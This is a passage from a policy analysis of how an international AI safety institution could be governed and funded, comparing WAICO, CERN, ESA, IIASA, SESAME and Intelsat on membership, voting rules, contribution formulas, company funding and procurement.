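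The Council will base members' annual contributions on the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, and none of these sources of funding affects a member's vote.

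The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to approve it (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Once the ministry has done so, the agreement will need approval from one more state to enter into force.

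This low threshold would let the organisation start quickly, but it might be very small. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. That slightly overstates the danger. If both members voted, they would have to agree, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained and abstentions did not count. The worry is still reasonable. CERN's treaty, by contrast, needed seven ratifications and three-quarters of the money before it could take effect. WAICO could open with China as host, initiator and by far its richest member.

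### How much of WAICO's work is safety research?

WAICO's purposes are broad enough to include safety research, since they cover AI risks and scientific cooperation, but the functions in Article 3 do not include testing frontier models. SESEC describes three priorities: building capacity (including training and joint research), matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. In November, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun again emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

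The Council could still create a safety laboratory as a subsidiary body without amending the treaty. Its researchers could download and study Chinese open-weight models without permission, and many of WAICO's members are likely to use those models. But American companies would be very unlikely to send an unreleased model to Shanghai. The civilian restriction might also cause arguments over hacking tests, because the same skills are useful to criminals, security firms and armies.

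SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will shape common standards or in effect adopt China's. Equal votes protect them only partly, because a ministry with no AI specialists can vote against a draft standard but will struggle to write a better one. Kenya had a similar problem in the Network's joint tests, where it contributed tasks that Singapore ran and scored. If WAICO's poorer members want influence, they should probably ask for places in the Secretariat and control over some of the research before they worry about the voting rules.

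### CERN's veto on new members

Article III of CERN's convention requires the unanimous consent of the member states before a new state can join. The applicant writes to the president of the council, who must inform the members at least three months before they discuss the request. States that had contributed to the temporary council and taken part in its work had the right to join without this consent.

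Requiring a unanimous vote to admit new members lets each founder keep out any state it considers unacceptable, but it also lets one member delay an applicant over an unrelated quarrel. NATO has the same rule, and Sweden waited almost two years to join because Turkey and then Hungary delayed their approval. The rule has done less harm at CERN, which has roughly doubled its membership from the original twelve states.

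CERN has a strict rule on who may join, although a new member gains access to few secrets. Article II of its convention forbids work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Another provision lets a member withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. An AI testing body would have much more to protect, so its founders would have a stronger reason to require a unanimous vote for admission. But if the body had 38 members, any one of them could veto an applicant.

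### Tiers of access

Founders can admit more states if the institution does not have to share all its information with every member. The European blueprint discussed earlier has full and partial members for this reason. An AI safety institution could have three tiers. Any state could join the outer tier, which would offer training, published methods and research on open-weight models. States in the middle tier would contribute money or staff and take part in confidential tests of models already on sale. States in the inner tier would receive sensitive findings about unreleased models.

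Even governments in the inner tier would rarely need access to the model itself. The institution's own staff could hold it, run the tests and give governments only the findings they need to act on. If the treaty forbids staff to take instructions from a government, as CERN's does, a company can judge the institution's security without having to trust every member equally. Founders should therefore separate the right to vote on the budget from the right to see a model, so that a state could vote without having access to models.

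A tiered club's treaty should require it to warn all members of dangers within a fixed period, with enough detail for them to protect themselves. Suppose the inner tier learns that a model can break into software used by hospitals in a hundred countries. Telling everyone immediately might help attackers, but waiting would leave hospitals in outer-tier countries exposed. Those countries' governments would have good reason to leave a body that kept quiet until its richest members were safe.

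Founders could publish criteria for promotion to the inner tier, such as vetted staff, secure computers and criminal penalties for leaks, and let any state that met them apply. If promotion instead depends only on whether existing members trust the applicant, the inner tier will probably resemble an existing military alliance. Published criteria would be fairer, but the founders could not fully enforce them against the developers' home governments. The United States could still tell American companies to withhold their models from a tier that included a state it distrusted. It did much the same to the British institute in September 2026, when Britain was an ally and a fellow member of the Network.

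### Can rivals share one institution?

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) shows that rivals can do research together during serious hostility. American and Soviet officials began discussing it in the 1960s, and scientific organisations from twelve countries signed its charter in London in October 1972. It opened at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, was American, and the first chairman of its council, Jermen Gvishiani, was Soviet. The two superpowers contributed equally, and each contributed more than any other member.

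IIASA's members were academies and similar bodies, so the founders avoided some of the diplomatic problems of a treaty. For example, East and West German organisations could both join before most Western governments had recognised East Germany. It also helped that researchers modelled energy, water, food and pollution, which affected both blocs, and could publish nearly everything. IIASA's later model of acid rain helped European governments negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions.

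Having academies as members did not insulate IIASA from governments for long, because the US National Academy of Sciences relied on federal money. The Reagan administration ended its support for IIASA in the early 1980s, amid budget cuts and suspicion of Soviet spying, and the academy left. Britain's Royal Society also withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society, took over the American membership and raised money elsewhere. IIASA survived because its other members kept paying. They might not have managed to keep it going if the United States had supplied most of the budget or owned the building.

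SESAME, a synchrotron laboratory in Jordan that opened in 2017, brings together governments with even worse relations. Its members include Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Egypt, Turkey, Cyprus and the Palestinian Authority. Iran and Pakistan don't recognise Israel, and Turkey doesn't recognise Cyprus. The founders copied much of CERN's structure and set SESAME up under UNESCO's auspices. Germany donated parts of an old synchrotron from Berlin, and the EU and CERN helped provide magnets for the new one.

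SESAME's members faced delays and more serious problems as they worked together. Sanctions stopped Iran from transferring its contributions through ordinary banks. In 2010, assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved in the project, although the attacks were probably connected with Iran's nuclear programme. SESAME stayed together partly because its members gained a facility they could not easily afford alone, and because scientists can use X-rays to study a protein or an ancient manuscript without revealing much to a neighbouring country.

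The United States and China need each other's equipment less, and AI is more central to their rivalry than acid rain was to the Cold War, but their governments have started to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

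The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The announcements did not include a joint laboratory, a shared list of forbidden uses or a right to test each other's models.

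These cases suggest that rivals could share a research institute but not a service that tests unreleased models. American and Chinese scientists could study open-weight models together, or compare methods of detecting whether a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. This joint work would still need some care, because better ways to find a model's weaknesses also help attackers. The incident channel might be a more realistic start, because each government can decide what to send and neither has to give the other access to its facilities.

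### Four ways to count votes

CERN and WAICO both use one state, one vote, which gives every member equal weight regardless of how much it pays. CERN's council normally decides by a simple majority of the members represented and voting, but it needs two-thirds of them to adopt the budget. It needs two-thirds of all member states to approve a new programme, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against.

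Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they pay more. At ESRF, the X-ray laboratory in Grenoble, a shareholder's votes and its contribution to operating costs both matched its stake in the company, according to Witte.

A double majority combines the two rules. A proposal needs the support of enough members, and those members must also provide enough of the money. The EU's Council uses a version of this for most of its laws, with population in place of money.

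The last rule limits votes on a programme to the states taking part in it. At CERN, a state must join at least one part of the basic programme. It can usually vote on a programme's affairs only if it takes part in that programme, or if the decision directly affects another programme it has joined. Major decisions are an exception. If the convention requires approval by two-thirds of all members and the matter directly concerns a programme, the proposal also needs approval by two-thirds of that programme's participants, so either group can block it.

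### The rules applied to a synchrotron

ESRF's historic shares show how much the choice matters. France had 27.5%, Germany 25.5%, Italy 15% and the United Kingdom 14%. Spain, Switzerland, a Nordic group and a Belgian-Dutch group held the other 18%, one with 6% and the other three with 4% each.

The table applies each rule to these eight shareholders, assuming they all vote. It is illustrative and does not reproduce ESRF's own majority rules. "Block" means having enough votes to stop the others from passing a proposal. For the programme vote, suppose that only Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and one 4% shareholder take part, with votes in proportion to their shares.

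| Rule | More than half: who can pass it? | More than half: who can block it? | Two-thirds: who can pass it? | Two-thirds: who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One shareholder, one vote** | Any five | Any four | Any six | Any three |
| **Weighted votes** | France and Germany (53%), or any other group with over 50% | France and Germany, or any other group with at least 50% | France and Germany with either Italy or the UK, or any other group with at least two-thirds | Any group with more than a third, such as France and the 6% shareholder |
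| **Double majority** | Any five with over 50% of the shares, such as France, Germany and any three others | Any four, or a group with at least 50% of the shares | Any six with two-thirds of the shares, such as France, Germany and any four others | Any three, or a group with more than a third of the shares |
| **Programme vote, weighted** | Germany and any other participant, or the other three together | Germany and any other participant, or the other three together | Germany with either Italy or the UK | Germany alone, or Italy and the UK together |

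Equal votes favour the small shareholders. The United Kingdom and the four smallest shareholders could pass an ordinary decision while paying only 32% of the costs. Three shareholders that pay 4% each could block a two-thirds decision, but France and Germany, which together pay 53%, could not block it by themselves.

How small states are grouped matters even more. The Nordic group contains four countries and the Belgian-Dutch group two. If every government had its own vote, the eight countries that pay 18% would hold eight of the twelve votes, or two-thirds. They could approve a programme and leave the other four to pay most of the cost. Large contributors would find this hard to accept, which helps explain why governments that share expensive equipment often link votes to payments.

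Under weighted voting, France and Germany could make ordinary decisions without anyone else. Raising the threshold to two-thirds would give Italy and the United Kingdom bargaining power, because France and Germany would need one of them. They would need only one, so the two could compete to offer better terms. The four small shareholders would have much less influence. Even with Italy, they hold 33% of the vote, just short of the share needed to block a decision.

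A double majority protects both large and small shareholders, but it also makes deadlock more likely. With a two-thirds threshold, the three smallest shareholders could block a proposal by number of members, and France could block it by shareholding with the help of one 6% shareholder. That may be tolerable for approving a building or a five-year budget, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to test a model that a company plans to release within days.

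Programme votes stop states from interfering in work they don't pay for, but they can give one participant much more power. Germany has no veto over two-thirds decisions in the full company. In the smaller programme group, it holds about 44% of the votes, so nothing can pass without it. If the participants had one vote each, any three could pass a proposal at either threshold, and Germany would lose its veto. Founders should work out the votes for each likely programme as well as for the whole institution.

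Weighted voting could remove most of the reason for other states to join an AI institution with a very large contributor. If votes at the European XFEL had been proportional to shares in 2010, for example, DESY, with 65%, could have passed any ordinary decision alone and would have needed only Sweden's 1.68% to reach two-thirds. The United States could reach a similar position in an AI institution by supplying most of the computers. Other members would then want a cap on its votes, a double majority for important decisions, or both.

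Voting by programme seems more promising if rivals do join. China could vote on accident-prevention research but not on hacking tests, and the United States could do the same in a programme led by China. The full council would still need to control the common budget and the rules that affect everyone, such as the duty to warn.

### Intelsat and votes based on use

Governments created Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network for telephone and television. Members' votes depended on their investment, and their investment later depended on how much they used the network. Under the interim agreement, the American company Comsat began with about 61% of the investment and managed the system. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus those of other members holding at least 12.5% of the total vote, so Comsat could block these decisions but not make them alone.

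Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each country's share of the investment depended on how much it used the satellites, and its votes on the board of governors were based on that share. As other countries made more calls, they had to invest more and gained more influence, so the American share fell without a new political negotiation each time. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held. Governments also met in an assembly, where each had one vote.

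*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, suggests modeling an international project to build artificial general intelligence on Intelsat. This is appealing because the United States could lead from the start, as it did with satellites, while other countries received a share of the benefits and some formal power. Intelsat also began under an interim agreement that left the permanent terms for later, which would suit a technology that changes faster than governments can negotiate.

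The comparison with Intelsat is weaker when it comes to bargaining power. The United States needed foreign partners in the 1960s because international telephone calls have to connect to someone abroad, but an AI developer can train and sell a model without partnering with a foreign government. Other countries would therefore have less bargaining power than Intelsat's members had, unless they controlled something essential, such as the equipment for making advanced chips. Broad membership was not guaranteed for Intelsat either. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a rival, Intersputnik.

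Basing votes on use would work best for a safety institution that runs a shared computing centre. A country whose researchers used 20% of the machine time would pay 20% of the cost and have 20% of the votes, perhaps with a minimum share for poorer members. Use is harder to measure when the institution tests models. A test of an American model could count as use by the United States, because its company gets the report, or by every country where people use the model. Counting it as American use would give the most votes to the government whose companies the institution was supposed to examine.

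## How is the bill divided?

Members need a budget before they can divide it, and its size depends mostly on what the institution does. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations and uses them to estimate what an AI body would cost with each of six functions.

| Function | Estimated cost per year | What could change the cost for AI |
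|---|---|---|
| **Building scientific consensus** | $5–50 million | Reports would need updating more often than climate reports, so experts would need pay |
| **Coordinating policy** | $50–500 million | More money would not settle disagreements about priorities |
| **Enforcing standards** | $50–500 million | There are many developers to check, unless the rules cover only the most capable models |
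| **Managing systemic risks and crises** | $100 million–1 billion | Existing agencies could handle some risks, such as disease |
| **Joint research** | $1–10 billion | Research on risks alone would be much cheaper |
| **Sharing benefits** | $1–10 billion | Access to models is fairly cheap, but internet connections for poor regions are not |

The ranges are wide because they are based on very different organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change spends about $10 million a year and relies on volunteers, while the International Space Station costs its member states $3 billion. None of the six functions quite fits a body that tests models and studies their risks. Curl expects such a body to need only enough computing power to test and adjust existing models.

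### What national institutes spend

National institutes are a better guide to the cost of testing. The British AI Security Institute had £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year, and its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million but did not say how many years it would cover. If it covers the three years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year. DSIT says the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

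Congress allotted the American centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Britain's £60 million is about eight times that, or $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet know the right figure.

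Computing power is the hardest item to budget for. Curl reports that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did cutting-edge research while spending $30 million a year on computing. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues' 2024 estimate for a European laboratory works out at about €122,500 per superchip, including buildings, cooling and connections. At that price, a thousand superchips would cost about €120 million, or €30 million a year if they lasted four years, before electricity and staff. The estimate assumed an order for 200,000 superchips, so a small buyer today might pay quite a different price.

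On these figures, a joint body that only tested models might need €100–200 million a year. One that also trained models for its own experiments could easily need €500 million.

Curl also proposes five principles for raising the money:

1. Compulsory contributions should reflect how much each member benefits from the institution.
2. Members that cannot pay should get some flexibility, but the institution should be able to penalise members that will not.
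3. The institution should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped.
4. Formal rules should govern gifts that donors earmark for particular purposes.
5. The institution should earn some of its own income to help cover its administrative costs.

### Income, equality, use or bargaining

Most large research organisations start from national income. Each member owes a share of the budget equal to its share of the members' combined income, and this amount is called its assessed contribution. Every member then pays the same fraction of its income, and the members can take the figures from published statistics instead of arguing about them. The drawback is that a member with a very large economy ends up paying for most of the institution.

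Equal shares avoid that, and they suit members of similar size. The two superpowers used them at IIASA, so neither could claim to own the institute. But if one country has twenty times the income of another and both pay the same amount, the poorer one pays twenty times as large a fraction of its income.

A third formula charges members according to use or benefit. The International Maritime Organization bases contributions on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization on each member's share of trade. Curl suggests that a joint research body could count the researchers, or their papers, from each country. If CERN charged members by their share of its personnel, Italy would pay more than Germany, because Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%. Germany now pays 20.4% of members' contributions and Italy 9.6%. On the 2026 budget, Germany's bill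 would fall by about 137 million Swiss francs and Italy's would rise by about 80 million.

Counting a country's researchers towards its bill would also give governments a reason to send fewer. Curl would limit this kind of manoeuvring by capping contributions and hiring on merit. But an AI safety institution will be short of specialists from the start, so it should probably not charge a country for supplying them.

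The institution could instead charge countries according to how many frontier models their companies produce, on the grounds that these companies create much of the risk. The United States and China would then pay nearly the whole bill. Either could avoid paying by not joining, and the institution would then lose the money and its best chance of access to the models.

Finally, members can bargain over their shares. France holds a larger share of the ESRF than Germany, although Germany has the larger economy, which makes sense because France hosts the laboratory. Bargaining lets founders charge the host for the jobs and prestige it gains, but it takes time, and a government that thinks it got a bad deal may want to renegotiate every member's share when another state joins.

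### How CERN calculates its scale

Under Article VII of CERN's convention, the council sets the scale of contributions every three years by a two-thirds majority of all member states. The scale is based on each state's average net national income at factor cost over the latest three years for which statistics exist. This income is roughly what a country's residents earn, after subtracting wear on buildings and machines and leaving out taxes on products. Averaging over three years keeps one recession from distorting the scale, but a country with a fast-growing economy pays too little for a while.

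In practice CERN's scale now changes every year. Germany's share was 21.13% for 2024, 20.76% for 2025 and 20.44% for 2026. According to CERN's figures for 2026, its 25 member states pay 1,232 million Swiss francs in total. Germany pays 252 million, the United Kingdom 186 million (15.07%), France 160 million (12.96%) and Estonia about 2 million.

Even a formula for dividing the bill leaves room for judgement. For CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, officials took national incomes for 2007–2009 from the OECD and estimated those of Bulgaria and Romania at 72.3% of gross domestic product. They converted most of the figures into Swiss francs at rates from July to October 2010. If a country's currency had risen sharply in those four months, its share would have increased even though its people were no richer.

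The convention allows three adjustments to the basic formula:

- **A ceiling.** The council may set a maximum percentage that any state has to pay towards a programme. It can later change the maximum by a two-thirds majority, but any state taking part in the programme can veto the change.
- **Relief.** The council may reduce a state's contribution because of special circumstances, including an income per person below a level that the council chooses.
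- **An entry payment.** A state that joins late pays something towards equipment the others have already bought. The money reduces the other members' contributions, and the council decides the amount.

When an institution lets one country pay less, the others usually have to pay more. In June 2022, CERN's council excused Ukraine, an associate member, from the second instalment of that year's contribution because of the Russian invasion. It raised the member states' contributions to make up the missing 500,000 francs. CERN could absorb this easily, but an institution with five members could find it much harder to excuse one of them.

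An AI institution would need to set its entry payment more carefully, because computers lose value quickly. CERN's rule refers to past capital expenditure, whereas the European Space Agency (ESA) links the payment to the current value of its assets. Suppose an institution buys €200 million of computers that will last four years, and a state with a 10% share joins after three. The state would pay €20 million based on the original cost, but only €5 million based on the remaining value. ESA's rule is fairer to the newcomer and would not put off a government that the other members want to join. The founders may still want some payment for test methods and software, whose value is harder to measure.

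### The influence of the largest payer

A large contributor can have more influence than its vote suggests. Research Professional News reports in *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation* that Germany's research ministry said publicly in 2024 that it could not afford the €4–5 billion it was expected to contribute to CERN's proposed next collider. CERN had estimated the total cost at about €16 billion. Germany has only one of 25 votes, but the other members would struggle to replace its share, which is more than a quarter of the total.

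Contributions also carry formal weight in votes of CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the council. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed both a simple majority of the states voting and the support of members that pay at least 51% of all contributions to recommend the report. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5%, which is just too little to block a recommendation under this rule. They could block one if Hungary, which pays less than 1%, joined them.

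A ceiling reduces this dependence on the largest member. In the following example, five states share an annual budget of €500 million. Their incomes are very unequal, as they would be if the United States joined an institution with several middle powers.

| State | National income (€ billion) | Bill by income (€ million) | With a 25% ceiling | With a 40% ceiling | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
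| **A** | 20,000 | 333.3 | 125 | 200 | 100 |
| **B** | 4,000 | 66.7 | 125 | 120 | 100 |
| **C** | 3,000 | 50 | 125 | 90 | 100 |
| **D** | 2,000 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 60 | 100 |
| **E** | 1,000 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 30 | 100 |

A has two-thirds of the total income, so it would pay two-thirds of the budget if the bill were divided by income alone. A 25% ceiling limits its bill to €125 million, which leaves €375 million for the others. If they divided that by income, B would pay €150 million, C €112.5 million, D €75 million and E €37.5 million. But B would exceed the ceiling too, so its bill is also limited to €125 million. C, D and E divide the remaining €250 million by income and pay €125 million, €83.3 million and €41.7 million respectively.

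If A stopped paying, the institution would lose a quarter of its budget instead of two-thirds. It could probably survive that by hiring fewer people and buying new equipment later. A would also have less leverage if it threatened to withdraw its money over an embarrassing test result.

The other members pay much more for this independence. B's bill almost doubles, and the bills of C, D and E rise to two and a half times what they were. E now pays a fraction of its income nearly seven times as large as A's. If C, D and E refused to pay more than their original bills, the ceiling would force the budget down to €200 million, with A, B and C paying €50 million each. A would then pay €283 million less than its original bill, and the institution's budget would be €300 million smaller.

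A ceiling also works only if there are enough members. With a 25% ceiling, four members must each pay exactly a quarter, and three cannot cover the budget. If A left and the others wanted to keep spending €500 million, E would owe €125 million, seven and a half times its original bill.

CERN and ESA avoid these problems because Europe has several large economies. Germany, the largest contributor to CERN, pays only 20.44% of its income-based contributions, so a 25% ceiling would not affect any member. An AI institution that included the United States would need either many more members or a higher ceiling. With a 40% ceiling, A would still pay €200 million, and the bills of the other four would rise by 80%. Founders could also let A donate a building or computers on top of its capped share, since losing a future gift would do less damage than losing money for salaries.

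### A compulsory core with optional programmes

ESA divides its work into mandatory activities, which every member pays for, and optional programmes, which members can decline. Slovenia's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske vesoljske agencije* (Uradni list RS, 2024) includes the ESA convention in English. Under the convention, the mandatory activities include studies of future projects, basic technological research, education and a science programme with its own satellites. Most other satellites, rockets and space transport are optional.

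Members pay for the mandatory part in proportion to their average national income over three years. No member has to pay more than 25% of it, and the council can grant temporary relief by a two-thirds majority. Each optional programme applies the same formula and ceiling to its participants only, who can unanimously choose another scale. A state takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested.

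The convention also discourages states from making a token contribution to an expensive optional programme just to get a vote on it. A state that joins an optional programme must normally pay a share of its cost equal to at least a quarter of the state's share of the mandatory budget. For example, a country that pays 8% of the mandatory budget must normally cover at least 2% of any optional programme it joins.

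The council sets the level of mandatory funding for five years at a time, and every member must agree. Towards the end of the third year it reviews that level and sets a new one for the next five years, so the old plan still has two years to run if the talks fail. This gives scientists unusually secure funding, but it also lets any one member hold down the budget. That would be dangerous for an institution that tests AI, because a government angry about a test result could block an increase that all the others wanted. An AI institution would be safer with a two-thirds majority vote and a limit on how fast any member's bill could grow.

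Mandatory activities take up about 20% of ESA's budget, according to The Space Review. Governments choose whether to fund the rest, and they expect contracts for their own companies in return. Under this arrangement, ministers approved €22.3 billion in contributions in November 2025, which ESA (2025) describes as the largest total in its history and 17% more than in 2022 after inflation.

Optional contributions can change quickly from one meeting to the next, however. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* reports that the United Kingdom's contribution fell from €1.878 billion to €1.706 billion. Because others paid more, its share dropped from 11.2% to 7.7%. Germany increased its contribution from €3.47 billion to just over €5 billion and now provides 23.11% of the total. ESA could cope with the British cut because Germany and others made up for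 it, but an AI laboratory with fewer members might have to close a team.

An AI institution could copy this structure with a larger mandatory part. All members would pay for secure computers, shared testing software, warnings about dangerous models and a basic set of tests. Any group of members could also pay for extra work, such as research grants or tests in their own languages. If the basic tests were optional, a government could stop paying for the ones that made its companies look bad.

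### Voluntary money and the World Health Organization

Curl reported in 2024 that over 75% of the annual budget of the World Health Organization (WHO) came from voluntary contributions, which donors could withdraw at any time. The International Organization for Migration depended on them for 95% of its budget that year. Donors also often earmark their contributions, so an organisation can have plenty of money for one disease and too little for general laboratory work.

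An institution that depends on voluntary contributions will be suspected of protecting its funding whenever it is slow to criticise a donor. Some observers believe that WHO delayed declaring the coronavirus an international emergency in January 2020 because it feared losing Chinese contributions. The evidence for this motive is weak. WHO also needed China's cooperation to get information about the outbreak, and its expert committee had disagreed about whether to declare an emergency. An AI tester would face such suspicion constantly, since almost any finding about an American or Chinese model will please one government and annoy the other.

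WHO's members accepted part of this criticism in 2022, when they agreed to raise compulsory contributions in steps towards half of its core budget. They were trying to fix a system that had developed over decades. The founders of an AI institution would find it easier to fund its core work through compulsory contributions from the start and keep voluntary money for extras such as one-off reports.

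Earmarking can also let a donor bypass the members' decisions. A government that lost a vote on research priorities could offer to pay for its preferred project anyway, and the staff would then spend time on it and on reporting back to the donor. Curl recommends rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for such gifts. An organisation would require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit any one donor's share of a programme's budget, and list in advance the conditions it would accept. For example, it might accept money restricted to vaccines but refuse money restricted to vaccines made in the donor's country.

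CERN and ESA both let their directors-general accept gifts as long as no condition conflicts with the organisation's purpose. Under a similar rule, an AI institution might accept a condition that the money go to research on detecting deception in models. A condition naming the company whose models researchers should examine would be unacceptable, because a government could use it to target a foreign competitor. This kind of rule would not stop a donor from hinting that next year's gift depended on this year's findings.

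### Fees and gifts from AI companies

AI companies have more money than most potential donors and an interest in the results. Many international organisations earn money from the industries they serve. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on its members' sales of standards. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, got 20.9% of its 2024 budget from activities such as selling publications and charging radio filing fees.

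Curl suggests that an AI body that enforced standards could charge for audits. If about 45 companies had the resources to build their own large models and each paid around $200,000, the fees would bring in roughly $10 million a year. The companies could afford this, since publicly traded American companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with one financial reporting law. But the fees would cover only about an eighth of the British institute's planned annual budget, and Curl's estimate assumes that member states make the audits compulsory by law.

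Compulsory fees matter for the institution's independence as well as its income. If a company can choose its tester, it can pay a more lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could go elsewhere for a better rating. An AI tester should therefore charge a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result, and the developer should have no say in who does the work. Even then, charging per test would give the institution a financial incentive to run unnecessary tests.

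An institution can become dependent on a donor even when the gifts fund outside research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money in the British institute's Alignment Project. *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* (Particle.news) reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution does not affect which projects receive grants. That is plausible, because the institute oversees the selection. But OpenAI has no duty to contribute to the next round, and the institute, which also tests OpenAI's models, has a reason to want another contribution.

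Companies can also contribute much more than governments do. The British government has promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. Because the lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, the conflict of interest is limited. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and researchers who build their methods around these models may find it hard to switch to others.

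Limits on each donor work less well with companies than with governments, because rival companies often want the same thing from a tester. If no company could provide more than 10% of the budget, five developers could still provide half of it, and all five might prefer tests that were easy to pass. The institution would therefore need to limit the industry's total contribution and use no company money for testing. It should also publish every gift, including computing credits and free access to models. No funding rule can stop a developer from threatening to withdraw access to its models.

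Governments could instead tax the companies and pay their ordinary contributions from the proceeds. A company could not withhold the tax over a test result it disliked, and its payments would not be tied to particular tests. The countries where the largest developers are based would be best placed to collect the tax, but they may not want to.

If the institution refused company money, it would depend on governments, which have interests of their own. Congress funds the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety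 are reporting* (2026). Dividing the cost among many governments would make it harder for any one of them to gain similar influence over a joint institution, provided the others could afford to keep it open without that government's money.

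## How are computing power and equipment bought?

A joint AI institution would spend much of its budget on computers, and members would want to know which countries' companies get the money. A minister who sends €50 million a year to a laboratory abroad can defend the payment more easily at home if some of it comes back as orders and wages. Contracts also give a country's engineers experience they can use elsewhere.

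Britain's dealings with ESA show how closely governments watch whether their contributions come back as contracts. ESA receives about 70–75% of the UK Space Agency's annual budget, according to the UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025). In 2022, British organisations were getting back 93p in contracts for every £1 Britain contributed, after ESA's overheads. The UK Space Agency formed a task force with ESA to find more work and ran 21 training courses for bidders. Its *Record UK contract wins through European Space Agency* reports that the return had reached 99p by the end of 2024, after British organisations won £844 million in contracts against an expected £732 million.

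An extra 6p in the pound is tiny compared with the total benefits the agency attributes to membership, which it estimated at £9.80 for every £1 in March 2025. The evaluation published that year put them at £7.49. But governments argue about the contracts because a finance ministry can count them exactly, which nobody can do for the wider benefits.

### Three ways to buy

Under competitive buying, the institution publishes what it needs, companies make offers, and the offer with the best combination of price and quality wins. This normally gives the most equipment for the money, but companies from a few countries with strong industries may win nearly all the contracts.

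Geographic return is a rule that a member country's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays. The institution compares each country's share of contracts with its share of funding, and steers work towards countries that have received too little. Under in-kind supply, members build parts themselves, or pay their own firms to build them, and give the institution the finished equipment instead of money.

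An institution can mix these methods. ESA's convention calls for competitive bidding except where this conflicts with other aims of the agency's industrial policy, such as giving every member a fair share of the work. A convention company in the EU, unlike a treaty organisation or an ERIC, would probably have to follow EU procurement law, so it could not easily favour firms by nationality.

### ESA's formula

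The ESA convention in Uradni list RS defines a member's return coefficient as its percentage share of contracts awarded among all members, divided by its percentage share of contributions. Ideally, every member would have a coefficient of 1.

Suppose a state pays 20% of a programme's costs and its firms win 15% of the €400 million in contracts, or €60 million. Its coefficient is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. With a floor of 0.9, its firms would be due 18% of the contracts, or €72 million, so the institution would have to move €12 million of work to them from firms in other countries.

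ESA weights contracts by their technological interest. For example, its council could count a euro spent on satellite design for more than a euro spent on routine construction. ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every five years. At each review, the council may change the minimum but can't set it below 0.8. If a member seems likely to fall below the minimum, the director-general must propose a remedy that takes precedence over ESA's usual contract rules.

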